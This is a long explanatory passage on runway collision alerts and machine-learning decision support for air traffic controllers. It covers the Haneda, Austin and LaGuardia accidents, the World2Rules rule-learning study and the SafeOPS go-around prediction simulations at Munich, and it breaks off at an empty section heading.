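TCAS II gives pilots no climb or descend instructions close to the ground, so it cannot prevent a runway collision. Runways also need a different kind of alert because aircraft routinely use the same runway a minute or two apart, so closeness alone does not indicate danger. Most runway alerts go to the control tower, where a controller has to notice them and radio the aircraft, while others go straight to drivers or pilots. The systems that airports and airlines use today, or may soon buy, compare positions and speeds with fixed limits and do not use machine learning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to learn such rules from accident reports instead.

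### From radar track to red light

The main US system, ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), is installed at 35 major airports. Its surface radar detects anything that reflects radio waves, including a truck, but cannot identify it. ASDE-X also locates aircraft and vehicles with transponders by *multilateration*, which calculates position from the differences in when the same signal reaches receivers around the airport. A signal that arrives a tenth of a microsecond later at one receiver than at another has travelled about 30 metres further. Many transponders also broadcast a position obtained from satellites, a method called ADS-B.

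ASDE-X combines these measurements into a *track* for each aircraft or vehicle, showing where it is and how it is moving. When two tracks point to a conflict on a runway, the tower gets a visual warning and an audible one. The software therefore needs a reliable track for both parties, as the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) on a collision at LaGuardia Airport explains. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

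Twenty US airports also have runway status lights, which work without a controller. Red *runway entrance lights* in the taxiway surface face anybody about to enter the runway. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft is approaching to land or preparing to take off. After a landing aircraft touches down, the lights at each intersection go out 2 to 3 seconds before the aircraft reaches it. The lights come on whether or not anybody is waiting to cross, so the system only has to track the aircraft on the runway. When the lights are off, a driver or pilot still needs the controller's clearance to enter. Under FAA guidance, pilots who have a clearance but see red lights should stop and query the clearance.

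Honeywell's SURF-A (surface alerts) warns pilots directly. It picks up transponder broadcasts from nearby aircraft and vehicles, and a voice in the cockpit calls out "traffic on runway" or "traffic behind". Thea Feyereisen of Honeywell told *Fast Company*, in an article republished by AviationPros, that a tower alert takes longer to reach pilots because the controller has to hear it and then find a gap on the radio. SURF-A avoids both delays, but the controller can't first check the alert against the rest of the traffic.

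### Haneda, 2 January 2024: a warning nobody noticed

A Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed after dark at Tokyo's Haneda Airport and struck a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 turboprop standing on the runway. Five of the six people on the Dash 8 died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped. The tower controller had told the Dash 8's crew to taxi to a holding point short of the runway and added "number one", meaning first in line to depart. The Dash 8's captain remembered being told to line up on the runway.

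According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the Dash 8 crossed the holding line 74 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, software that monitors runway occupancy turned the runway yellow on the tower's screens and changed the colour of both aircraft's labels. This warning began at 17:46:20, 67 seconds before the aircraft collided at 17:47:27, and stayed on until 17:47:28. If noticing, deciding, relaying and turning away had taken 28 seconds, as in the earlier invented example of a conflict alert, the tower would have had 39 seconds to spare.

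The tower had 14 displays that could show the warning, but none of the three controllers investigators asked recalled seeing it. The tower controller was responsible for five aircraft, had just refused a request to bring arrivals closer together, and was watching a queue on a taxiway, mindful of a wingtip collision near another of Haneda's runways six months earlier. The warning made no sound. The tower had no procedure for responding to it and gave no formal training on it.

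The controllers also distrusted the software. Its designers had added safety margins for position errors, so it sometimes warned of two aircraft on a runway when only one was there. It could also warn about normal, safe situations. The coordinator, who stood behind the tower controller, normally did not expect to act on a warning. The warning failed because nobody noticed it, but a controller with these attitudes might have let the landing continue even after noticing it.

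Another controller, who coordinated departures at the radar facility that handles Haneda's approaches, saw the Dash 8 apparently entering the runway and expected the Airbus to go around. Fifteen seconds before the collision, this controller asked the tower over a loudspeaker what was happening with the Airbus, but did not mention the Dash 8. The approach looked normal to the tower controller, who did not understand the question. The Airbus was then at about 100 feet, and an immediate order to go around might still have worked. But only the tower was in contact with the crew, and 10 seconds later the tower controller was slowing down the next arrival.

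Haneda also had *stop bars*, rows of red lights at the holding points, but they were out of service for renewal. They would probably have made no difference, because the airport used them mainly when visibility was 600 metres or less, and that evening visibility was at least 10 kilometres.

Japan has since added an audible alarm, according to The Japan News' *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026). The military-run tower at New Chitose Airport had already been using a three-stage alarm since 2013. Japan has also told ICAO that it has strengthened the alerts at its major airports and is expanding its use of runway status lights. A sound is much harder to miss than a change of colour, but it makes each false alarm more disruptive. Unless the software produces fewer false alarms, controllers may learn to ignore the sound too. The investigation was still open in January 2026.

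### Austin, February 2023: no alert at all

In thick fog at Austin, Texas, a controller cleared a Southwest Airlines jet to take off and a FedEx cargo aircraft to land on the same runway. The controller could not see the Southwest jet, and the tower had no surface detection equipment, so no alert was possible. A FedEx pilot saw the outline of the other aircraft's wing at the last moment and pulled up, without having to wait for anyone to relay a warning.

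Honeywell recreated the encounter in late 2025 with a Boeing 757 at Kansas City. The company estimates that SURF-A could have given the FedEx crew another 28 seconds to react. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.1 nautical miles and descends about 350 feet in that time. The crew would therefore have heard the alert while still several hundred feet up, where a go-around is routine.

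The claim is plausible because both aircraft were airliners with transponders and the conflict existed well before the landing. But it is the manufacturer's estimate from a staged flight, where crews know that an alert is coming. The figure also does not measure how often the same settings would produce an alert when the aircraft ahead was about to leave the runway in time.

Surface detection equipment in the tower could also have helped, though less. Under the invented figures given earlier, a controller would have needed 16 of the 28 seconds to notice the alert, decide what to do and radio the crew. Austin has since received the equipment.

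### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026: a red light and a green light

At LaGuardia Airport in New York, an Air Canada Express regional jet landed at night and hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The truck, call sign Truck 1, was leading seven vehicles to an emergency on another aircraft. The collision occurred at about 23:37:24, according to preliminary NTSB data.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
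|---|---|
| 137 | The tower controller clears the jet to land |
| 97 | Another truck in the convoy calls the tower, but a simultaneous transmission blocks the call |
| 40 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 33 | The red entrance lights come on at the crossing; the convoy is stationary |
| 20 | The controller clears Truck 1 and its convoy to cross; the jet is at about 130 feet |
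| 17 | Truck 1's crew repeats the clearance and starts to move |
| 13 | The jet crosses the start of the runway |
| 12 to 9 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down; Truck 1 has passed the holding line at 24 mph |
| 4 | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again; the jet's crew applies brakes and reverse thrust |
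| 3 | The red lights go out as Truck 1 reaches the edge of the runway |
| 0 | The jet hits Truck 1 at about 90 knots |

ASDE-X gave no alert. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, and they were standing so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven. Without a reliable track for Truck 1, the software could not predict a conflict with the jet. The entrance lights worked as designed because they needed only the jet's track.

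The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* emphasizes the missing transponders. The FAA had recommended them for airport emergency vehicles in May 2025, but the Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, had not installed them. They might have gained little time. Truck 1 was stationary until 17 seconds before the collision, so ASDE-X would probably have had to detect it moving before predicting a collision. The controller told the truck to stop about 8 seconds after it set off. An automatic alert might have come a few seconds earlier, but the controller would still have had to radio the truck.

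The first instruction to stop seems to have come in time for Truck 1 to stop short of the runway. WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026) places it 9 seconds before the crash. Judging from the NTSB's positions and speeds, the truck was then roughly 300 feet from the runway and traveling at about 20 mph. With 2 seconds to react and moderate braking of 0.3 g, it could have stopped in about 100 feet. By the second instruction, it was traveling at 29 mph with little more than 100 feet left, and on the same assumptions it would have needed about 175 feet to stop.

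The truck's crew did not realise in time that the controller was talking to them. The turret operator heard "stop stop stop" but did not know who it was for. When he heard the call again with the truck's name, he noticed that they had already entered the runway. The controller was handling the runway and the ground traffic on two frequencies while a colleague dealt with the emergency. Gadget's *AI tool takes on airport chaos* describes an incident ten days earlier at New York's JFK Airport, where a controller radioed almost the same words to an airliner that was moving towards a runway in front of a landing jet, and its crew stopped. A warning that a controller relays by voice can work within seconds, but only if the right crew knows at once that the call is for them.

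The red lights could warn the truck's crew directly, without a controller relaying the warning. They had been on for 13 seconds when the controller cleared the truck to cross, and they stayed on until it reached the runway. John Cox, a former airline pilot, told WTOP News that the truck should never have entered the runway while they were lit. Jeff Guzzetti, another safety specialist, said that the dark and the wet pavement may have made them hard to see. The NTSB has not established whether the crew saw them. If they did, they faced an automatic warning that conflicted with a controller's instruction, as the Tupolev crew did at Überlingen.

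The timing of the lights may also need to be reconsidered. A vehicle waiting behind the holding line cannot get onto the runway in the 2 or 3 seconds between the lights going out and the aircraft passing, but a truck already moving at 30 mph covers about 130 feet in 3 seconds.

SURF-A would not have helped, because it cannot detect a truck without a transponder. Even if the truck had carried one, an alert when it crossed the holding line, at about the moment the jet touched down, would have left the pilots about 7 seconds to stop a jet travelling at 128 knots. An earlier alert would have had to treat a truck waiting or moving well short of the runway as a threat, and vehicles routinely wait and move there without danger.

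The NTSB found that having two controllers in the tower was consistent with the normal schedule for that shift, but late flights had pushed traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double what was scheduled. In August, CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* reported, citing a government source, that two other controllers had gone home early. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its final report is not expected before March 2027.

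### Learning the rules from accident reports

Carnegie Mellon researchers want software that can forecast a runway conflict and explain why it counts as a conflict. They started with Amelia, about 10 terabytes of FAA surface-movement data from 42 US airports over two years. They used it to train Amelia-TF, a neural network that forecasts where aircraft on the ground will go next. A second program, World2Rules, is meant to check those forecasts against readable safety rules and show which rule the predicted movement would break.

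The program in *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) derives its rules from accident and incident reports and from pictures of routine traffic in the Amelia data. A large language model turns each report into simple facts, such as "aircraft B is landing on runway R", using only 13 terms that human experts chose beforehand. A second model, which can interpret images, does the same for the pictures. The reports supply examples of danger, and the pictures supply examples that the rules must not flag.

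An existing program called Popper then searches for general rules that cover all the dangerous examples and none of the safe ones. This technique is called *inductive logic programming*. One of the resulting rules says, in simplified form:

B is landing on runway R, and A is crossing runway R → A and B are in conflict

Language models sometimes invent facts or get them wrong, and a single false fact can make a consistent set of rules impossible. World2Rules therefore pairs each report with one routine scene, runs Popper on the pair alone, and discards the pair if no rule fits. It then adds the surviving pairs to a common pool one at a time, keeping each only if Popper can still find rules that classify the whole pool correctly. If only some of a pair's examples prevent this, it tries to keep the rest. Finally, it drops any rule that covers less than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the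 most widely applicable rule. With 300 reports, this left 15 rules.

The researchers tested these on 38 runway scenarios, 28 of them real, which contained 44 dangerous cases and 44 safe ones. The rules caught 88.6% of the dangerous cases, or 39 of 44, and raised no false alarms. The researchers summarise this as an *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

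World2Rules had a precision of 100% and a recall of 88.6%, which gives an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules that GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%. Popper scored 50.8% without the step-by-step filtering. More reports helped World2Rules a great deal, as it caught only 36.4% of the dangerous cases when it had learned from ten reports.

The rules raised no false alarms in 44 safe cases, but that is too few cases to show that false alarms would be rare in use. Rules that wrongly flagged 6.6% of safe situations would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 44. Haneda handles about 1,300 take-offs and landings a day, so if each involved one safe situation, that rate would produce about 86 false alarms a day. The test therefore cannot rule out a worse nuisance-alert problem than the one that led Haneda's controllers to disregard their warnings.

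It is also unclear how much machine learning adds. To check that the 13 terms could describe every test case, the researchers wrote a set of rules by hand, and these rules classified every case correctly. Comparing them with the learned rules would be unfair, because the researchers wrote them specifically for the test cases. Still, the result suggests that experts could write rules this simple without machine learning. Learned rules would be more valuable if there were many more terms, but the researchers expect that to make the search for rules harder.

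World2Rules is far from ready for use in a tower. Its rules describe a single moment and contain no speeds or times, so they cannot be used to work out how many seconds remain. People prepared the facts for the test by hand, and the researchers did not test the rules on live surveillance data or on Amelia-TF's forecasts. The rule about crossing in front of a landing aircraft fits the LaGuardia case exactly, but the software would have needed data showing that Truck 1 was crossing, and ASDE-X could not track the truck.

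Radio calls could supply some of that missing information. MITRE's *Using AI for Risk Discovery and Resolution in Aviation* describes neural networks that transcribe speech in near-real time, trained on hundreds of thousands of exchanges between controllers and pilots. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with the FAA, argues that combining speech with surveillance could reveal some conflicts much sooner. At LaGuardia, the controller gave the conflicting clearance 3 seconds before the truck moved, and at Austin the two clearances also contradicted each other. This method would have found nothing wrong at Haneda, because the controller gave a correct instruction and the crew read it back correctly. MITRE gives no error rates, and an alert that depends on speech recognition would fail whenever the software transcribed a runway number incorrectly.

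### What a cockpit alert costs

The main argument for alerting pilots directly is that the controller may be overloaded. At Haneda, a warning was on the tower's screens for more than a minute, but the Airbus crew didn't know about it. A cockpit alert could have warned them if the Dash 8 was broadcasting its position.

False alarms are harder to avoid than this case suggests. The Haneda controller planned to put the Dash 8 on the runway as soon as the Airbus had passed and have it take off before the next arrival landed. The crew of that next arrival would have been approaching an occupied runway in normal operations. If a cockpit alert went off every time this happened, crews would soon ignore it. Designers can delay the alert until the other aircraft clearly won't leave in time, but crews then lose some of the extra seconds the alert is meant to give them.

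The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the aircraft is doing. A landing crew that reacts to one goes around, which burns fuel, takes several minutes and gives the controller another aircraft to fit into the sequence. These consequences are minor compared with a collision, so the cost-loss rule favours going around even when the alert is probably wrong.

Stopping during take-off becomes much riskier as speed increases, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft that brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared needs about 280 metres to stop from 80 knots and about 860 metres from 140 knots, before counting the pilot's reaction time. A crew that rejects a take-off late because of a false alarm may run off the end of the runway. Airlines therefore train pilots to continue the take-off beyond a calculated decision speed unless the aircraft cannot fly,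 and makers of cockpit systems already suppress many lesser warnings during the high-speed part of the take-off run. A runway alert would need similar limits, even though an aircraft ahead is one of the few hazards that could justify stopping at high speed.

Pilots and controllers may also act on different information. TCAS II computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres, but SURF-A only announces the traffic, and the crew must decide how to respond. If a landing crew hears the alert and goes around while the aircraft below continues its take-off, both will be climbing in the same direction, and the controller may not learn of the alert until the crew has time to report it. The controller can see both aircraft on radar, if not through the window, and is better placed than either crew to separate them. Sending the alert to the tower and the cockpit simultaneously would reduce this problem.

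Runway alerts also lack the special legal status of resolution advisories. This hardly matters to a landing crew, who may always go around. It matters more when a controller has told a crew to cross or take off at once, and LaGuardia is a reason to decide beforehand whether the crew should follow the controller or the alert. A rule that crews always follow the more restrictive of the two would be easy to remember and would seldom cause more than a short delay, except during a fast take-off run.

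The evidence supports cockpit alerts more strongly for landing aircraft than for aircraft already taking off. These alerts cannot replace tower surveillance, because the tower's radar can at least detect a vehicle that is not broadcasting.

### What US rules require

Since 2020, US rules have required most aircraft at busy airports to broadcast their position by ADS-B, but have not required airliners to carry equipment that receives those broadcasts and warns of a runway conflict. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require these cockpit alerts, as well as surface detection equipment at all airports. The NTSB cannot impose either measure, and both were still recommendations in spring 2026. Controllers at some smaller airports had no automatic alerts and were watching their runways through binoculars.

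In March 2026 Honeywell expected FAA approval for SURF-A within the year. Approval would allow airlines to install it but not require them to. The company puts the price in the tens of thousands of dollars per aircraft. Transponders on emergency vehicles were also voluntary in April 2026. That month the Port Authority said it had made no equipment changes and would wait for the NTSB's preliminary report before deciding on any.

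## Predicting go-arounds for the tower controller at Munich

A go-around takes an aircraft away from an unsafe landing but can bring it close to another aircraft that has just taken off from the same runway. The tower controller may then have only seconds to separate them. Researchers on SafeOPS, a European project coordinated by the Technical University of Munich, used machine learning to predict go-arounds while the arriving aircraft was still several miles out. Unlike collision and runway alerts, which project the movements of two aircraft, this model has to predict a pilot's decision, often before the pilot has made it. The researchers then had five controllers handle simulated traffic with the predictions on a screen.

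### How a go-around becomes a conflict

Beller, Özer and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, describe a runway at Munich where arrivals follow each other 5 nautical miles apart and the controller fits one departure into each gap. The departing aircraft lines up on the runway once the first arrival has touched down and rolled past it. The controller clears it for take-off when that arrival has left the runway. By then the second arrival is 2.7 miles away.

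If the second arrival lands, there is no conflict, because it is on the ground while the other aircraft climbs away. If it goes around, both are in the air, and the one behind can catch up quickly because it already has flying speed. Munich's published procedures send both aircraft straight ahead and then left, onto tracks that depend on the same radio beacon. Noise rules and terrain often stop designers from keeping such routes apart. In cloud, the controller must keep the two aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 300 metres vertically.

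The controller may also learn of the go-around late, because pilots fly the aircraft and navigate before they talk to the controller, and in cloud nobody in the tower can see the aircraft start to climb.

Crews abandon about 3 in 1,000 approaches, and few of these go-arounds lead to a conflict with a departing aircraft. This happens only if traffic is dense, the departure is on a conflicting route and the controller cannot separate the two aircraft by eye. Controllers told the researchers that visibility at Munich is too poor for visual separation about 20 to 25% of the time.

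### What the model uses and how often it is right

The SafeOPS model classifies each approach as a go-around or a landing. *Human interpretability framework for the selected user stories* (Hernández, Argerich and Beller, 2022) describes a version built with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The Munich data covered nearly two years and 227,044 approaches, of which 646 ended in a go-around, or about one a day.

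The inputs came from aircraft transponder broadcasts and routine airport weather reports. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) lists them for every half mile of the last 10 miles. They include the aircraft's speed, height, rate of descent and deviation from the ideal approach path, along with wind, visibility and cloud. Others describe the traffic, such as the time since the last departure, how fast the aircraft is closing on the one ahead, and the number of go-arounds at the airport in the previous 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The project's requirements also included the pilots' control inputs, but the final list has none, so the model can detect that an approach is too fast but not that the captain has already decided to abandon it.

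The model makes a prediction at fixed distances from the runway. In the simulation, the arriving aircraft flew at 135 knots and began its go-around 0.9 miles out, so the time between prediction and go-around is

seconds = (distance − 0.9) ÷ 135 × 3,600

| Distance from the runway | Time before the go-around | Precision | Recall | Correct warnings, inferred from the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
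| 6 miles | 136 seconds | 91% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| 4 miles | 83 seconds | 87% | 21% | 27 of 31 |
| 2 miles | 29 seconds | 88% | 34% | 44 of 50 |

The last column is reconstructed from the published percentages, which are given to two decimal places and match a test on one-fifth of the data with 129 go-arounds. If the reconstruction is right, the precision at 6 miles depends on only 11 warnings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. At 4 miles, the interval runs from about 70% to 96%. The three precision figures are therefore too uncertain to rank, but recall clearly rises as the aircraft gets closer.

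Go-arounds are as rare as the hazard in the earlier example, where a model with a recall of 90% had a precision of only 21%. The SafeOPS model has much higher precision because it rarely issues a warning. At 4 miles, it seems to have wrongly flagged 4 of about 45,000 landings, but because it warns so rarely, it also missed four out of five go-arounds.

At Frankfurt, where the data covered 377,712 approaches, the 6-mile prediction caught 21% of go-arounds, compared with 8% at Munich, but its precision at Frankfurt was 78%.

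### Five controllers and a television

The researchers ran the simulation in workshops in the summer of 2022. Each controller watched an imitation radar screen, usually a television in a conference room, and gave spoken instructions to an operator who steered the two simulated aircraft. The arriving aircraft appeared in yellow and turned red when the system predicted a go-around. For comparison, the controllers also handled one landing and one go-around without any prediction.

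The researchers programmed the warnings in advance instead of running the model. They set each one to appear at 6, 4 or 2 miles and to be either true or false. After a true warning, the arrival went around at 0.9 miles unless the controller ordered this earlier, and after a false one, it landed unless the controller intervened. The controllers chose 0.9 miles because the departing aircraft has roughly matched the arrival's speed by then, which brings the two closest together.

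These are the results that Beller and colleagues reported for two medium-sized twin-engine aircraft:

| Run | Closest distance | Smallest height difference when within 3 miles | Controller actions, total | Actions with both aircraft airborne | Arrival lands | Departure uses its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-around, no prediction | 3.6 km | 48 m | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| True warning at 2 miles | 3.8 km | 44 m | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
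| True warning at 4 miles | 4.5 km | 1,058 m | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| True warning at 6 miles | 5.5 km | 1,067 m | 5 | 1 | No | No |
| Landing, no prediction | – | – | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| False warning at 2 miles | – | – | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| False warning at 4 miles | 4.5 km | 1,058 m | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| False warning at 6 miles | – | – | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |

Without a prediction, the controller had already cleared the departure to take off and the arrival to land when the go-around began. The controller turned the arrival left onto a heading of 180 degrees, told the departure to continue straight ahead, and arranged both changes with the next sector's controller. The aircraft still came within 1.93 miles of each other at nearly the same height, breaking both separation limits. That distance is more than 3.5 kilometres, so they were never close to colliding, and the benefit the simulation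 can measure is a restored safety margin rather than an avoided collision.

The warning at 2 miles did not change how controllers handled the traffic. The controller had already given the take-off clearance when the arrival was 2.7 miles out, 19 seconds before the warning at 135 knots. Beller and colleagues attribute the small differences in distance to experimental imprecision. In principle, a controller could cancel the clearance, but the departing aircraft might then run off the end of the runway while trying to stop. Controllers did expect a 2-mile warning to improve their situational awareness, which the simulation's measures could not capture.

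At 4 miles, the departing aircraft was on the runway but had not yet been cleared for take-off. The controller withheld the clearance, told the arrival to go around because the runway was blocked, and cleared the departure once the arrival had turned away. The two aircraft were more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 miles of each other. The controller had less to do, and had to do only one of the remaining tasks while both aircraft were in the air. The arrival also turned only after reaching the lowest altitude at which controllers may normally give headings.

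When the arrival was 6 miles out, the departure was still waiting beside the runway. The controller kept it there, cleared the arrival to land, and left the arriving crew to decide whether to continue or go around. This gave the largest separation between the two aircraft, but the departure lost its chance to take off ahead of the arrival, whether or not the warning was correct.

The 2-mile warning came 29 seconds before the go-around, slightly more than the 28 seconds that people and aircraft needed in the earlier invented example. It still failed, because the deadline that mattered was the take-off clearance, which the controller had given 19 seconds before the warning. The 6-mile warning came 88 seconds before the clearance, and the 4-mile warning 35 seconds before it. Withholding a clearance takes almost no time, because the controller only has to say nothing. A prediction that changes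 what the controller is about to do can therefore work with much less notice than one that requires an aircraft to manoeuvre.

In the 2022 report, Beller and colleagues describe further runs in which a heavy four-engine aircraft took off, to test whether the arriving aircraft would fly into its wake. The arriving aircraft did not enter the wake in any run, with or without a prediction.

### The false alarm that comes true

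A false warning at 4 miles produced the same traffic as a true one. The controller held the departure on the runway. This blocked the arrival from landing, so the controller ordered a go-around. The arrival, which would have landed without the warning, had to fly a second approach, and the controller had to perform one more action than in a normal landing.

Anyone who later checked the prediction against the record would find a predicted go-around followed by a go-around, and would count it as correct. If *p* is the model's true precision and controllers respond in this way to a share *a* of its false alarms, the precision that the airport observes is

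observed precision = *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

When controllers act on every warning, *a* is 1 and the observed precision is 100% whatever the value of *p*. This would be true even for a program that picked aircraft at random and was right 3 times in 1,000.

With conflict alerts, intervention makes a good warning look like a false alarm. In the SafeOPS scenario, intervention at 4 miles makes a false alarm look like a good warning, because the controller causes the predicted go-around. Nobody can confirm the true warnings either, because the crew never gets close enough to the runway to make the decision the model predicted.

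A later investigation would give only part of the answer. Flight data might show that the aircraft was far too fast at 4 miles, but crews often correct such errors before landing. Beller and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 report that classifying a prediction afterwards "is not trivial" and would require investigating the situation in detail.

The problem would get worse if developers retrained the model on traffic that its own warnings had altered. Each false alarm would enter the new training data as a go-around, as if the warning had been correct. At the reported precision this would do little damage, since the 4 false alarms in the test would make up only 3% of the go-arounds in the new data. But if the developers lowered the warning threshold and precision fell to 50%, with recall still at 21%, there would be 27 false alarms for every 129 real go-arounds, and 17% of the go-around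 examples would be wrong. Raising recall, the usual purpose of a lower threshold, would add more false alarms at that precision.

False alarms could also affect predictions within the same hour, because one of the model's inputs is the number of recent go-arounds at the airport. A go-around ordered by the controller after a false warning would raise that number for the aircraft behind. Whether this would make another warning more likely depends on how the trained model uses the number.

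Airports could avoid most of this by comparing the model's predictions with what crews do for a few months before showing them to controllers. Airports would be no worse off than today, when controllers have no predictions. Once the system was in use, the airport could record who started each go-around and exclude those that controllers ordered after a warning from both the accuracy figures and the training data. Measuring precision would then depend on warnings that left the crew free to land. The 6-mile tactic always leaves the crew free to land, so each departure it delays also provides a fair test of the prediction.

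### Whether the warnings are worth their cost

False warnings seem likely to prevent few landings. If the test figures held for the whole Munich data set, the 4-mile prediction would have given about 135 correct warnings and 20 false ones in nearly two years. If controllers had acted on all of them, they would have sent away only 20 aircraft that would otherwise have landed, out of more than 226,000. At 6 miles there would have been about 55 warnings, and a departure would have lost its gap each time.

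Beller and colleagues leave open what precision would justify these losses, and recommend a cost-benefit analysis to set a minimum. A version of the cost-loss rule gives a rough answer at 4 miles. Let *B* be the value of avoiding a loss of separation and *G* the cost of an unnecessary go-around. Acting on a warning pays if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

At a precision of 87%, *B* only has to exceed about 15% of *G*. At 70%, the lower end of the confidence interval, it has to exceed 43%. Most controllers would probably accept an unnecessary go-around to avoid a loss of separation. The calculation assumes that the go-around would otherwise cause a conflict. The controller can judge whether it would from the weather and the departure's route.

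A stronger objection is that the system would seldom help. With about one go-around a day and a recall of 21%, Munich would get a correct 4-mile warning about every five days. The controllers said that in good visibility they would separate the aircraft by eye and use the prediction only for awareness. If go-arounds were equally likely in all weather, a correct warning in poor visibility would come about once every three weeks. Go-arounds are probably more common in bad weather, which would shorten the interval, but many would not conflict with a departure.

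### Why the researchers accepted so many missed go-arounds

The researchers tuned the model for precision because the controllers wanted to avoid nuisance alerts. Missed go-arounds worried them less, since a controller who gets no warning is in the same position as today. That reasoning is sound as long as controllers do not take the lack of a warning to mean that the aircraft will land. When the model gives no warning at 4 miles, the chance of a go-around falls only from about 2.8 to 2.3 in 1,000, which is too small a drop to justify clearing another aircraft to take off.

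Controllers might still come to rely on the absence of a warning after months with the system. Beller and colleagues say in the 2022 report that only long-term studies could reveal such misuse or a loss of skill.

High precision brings a different risk. In *Integrated risk framework*, Abate and Humm (2022) explain that controllers in heavy traffic prefer definite information to a probability, and that the tool's precision lets them treat a predicted go-around as almost certain. The main danger they identify is that controllers will take the prediction as exact, become overconfident and issue conflicting clearances. Abate and Humm consider this highly unlikely and much smaller than the expected benefits. But about one in eight warnings at 4 miles is wrong, and the design encourages controllers to treat the warnings as nearly certain.

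That judgement came from a risk model and controllers' opinions, not from observed errors. Abate and Humm adapted EUROCONTROL's Accident-Incident Model, which represents an accident as a series of failed safety barriers and divides each barrier into the tasks that support it. Some barriers fail only if several things go wrong together, such as a controller giving a wrong clearance and the pilot carrying it out without noticing. Abate and Humm marked the tasks that a go-around prediction would affect, and controllers judged how much each would improve or deteriorate. The controllers expected to gain time to check the traffic and prepare alternative plans. This method is good at finding where a new tool might cause trouble, but it cannot measure how often overconfident controllers would make mistakes.

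Abate and Humm set two conditions for controllers to accept such a tool. Controllers must find its predictions mostly correct in their own experience, and they need training and clear guidelines on how to respond. Controllers in Haneda's tower had neither training nor a procedure for its runway warning. The first condition is hard to meet because warnings would be infrequent and the 4-mile tactic would make all of them appear correct. Controllers could come to trust the model without learning anything about its accuracy.

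Explanations might give controllers better grounds for trusting a prediction. If several crews have reported strong crosswinds and the display then shows wind as the reason for a predicted go-around, the crews' reports give the controller some independent support for the prediction. Hernández and colleagues argue that explanations could also help users discard misleading predictions. Abate and Humm warn that controllers may have no time to read explanations in heavy traffic, so they would be more useful in training than in the 35 seconds before a take-off clearance.

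### The decision to land

The prediction does not change the captain's authority to go around at any time, or to land once cleared. At 6 miles the controllers left that choice with the crew. At 4 miles they ordered a go-around, which a crew must normally obey, so the captain could no longer choose to land. Such an order replaces the captain's decision with a statistical estimate of what the captain would do, although the captain knows more about the state of the approach.

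The controller could instead ask the crew whether their approach is stable. The 35 seconds between the 4-mile warning and the usual moment for the take-off clearance are enough for a short question and answer. If the crew said yes, the controller would have a reason to let the departure go. But the question would interrupt the pilots at a busy time and might make them more likely to go around. A crew 4 miles out may also not yet know whether it will need to go around. The simulation could not test the effect of asking because no pilots took part. The 2022 report also suggests using late warnings to brief the arriving crew on a different go-around route before they need it.

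### From a staged exercise to a working tower

The simulation is good evidence of which tactics controllers would choose, but weak evidence of how well they would respond in practice. The controllers knew beforehand whether each run would end in a go-around, so they could not be surprised by one or miss the warning. The exercise therefore left out most of the time they would spend noticing a warning and deciding how to respond.

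The study also cannot show that controllers would trust the tool. The 2022 report concludes that the simulations "demonstrate" controllers' willingness to use predictions in their decisions, but the later paper by Beller and colleagues says that the researchers presumed this willingness. The later description is more accurate, because the workshops were meant to find out what controllers would do with a prediction if they used it. All five controllers agreed on the tactics, which suggests that the tactics follow from the position of the departing aircraft.

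The separation figures apply to one scenario, with no wind, fixed aircraft weights and speeds, and a go-around that always began at the same point. A real crew can abandon the approach at any point down to touchdown. Beller and colleagues planned to program the controllers' tactics into an automated simulation and vary these conditions over many runs. That would test whether the extra separation persists under other conditions, but not whether people would follow the tactics.

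The model also needs to work in real time. Its results came from recorded data that the researchers had cleaned and combined afterwards, and the 2022 report describes live prediction as the next technical step. A few seconds of processing would hardly matter at 6 miles, but at 4 miles they would use up part of the 35 seconds before the clearance.

Among other research groups' models, one for Denver gives yes-or-no go-around predictions for a moving window of time, and one from 2022, which drew on simulations with pilots, updates the probability continuously along the approach. Hernández and colleagues also tried a second type of SafeOPS model that makes predictions at fixed time intervals. According to Beller and colleagues, earlier studies had generally assumed that such predictions would help controllers, and nobody had investigated how to fit them into a tower's work. Continuous predictions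 would need that investigation even more than fixed ones, because a warning could appear, disappear and return while the controller was deciding whether to clear the departure.

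## When controllers disagree with the software

The Munich simulations were based on the assumption that controllers would act on a prediction. In practice, controllers leave many alerts unanswered or choose a different solution, and they are usually allowed to. The best field evidence comes from US control centres, where fixed rules, not machine learning, trigger the conflict alerts. The most detailed experiment, by the European project MAHALO, gave controllers advice from machine-learning models.

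### What the disagreement is about

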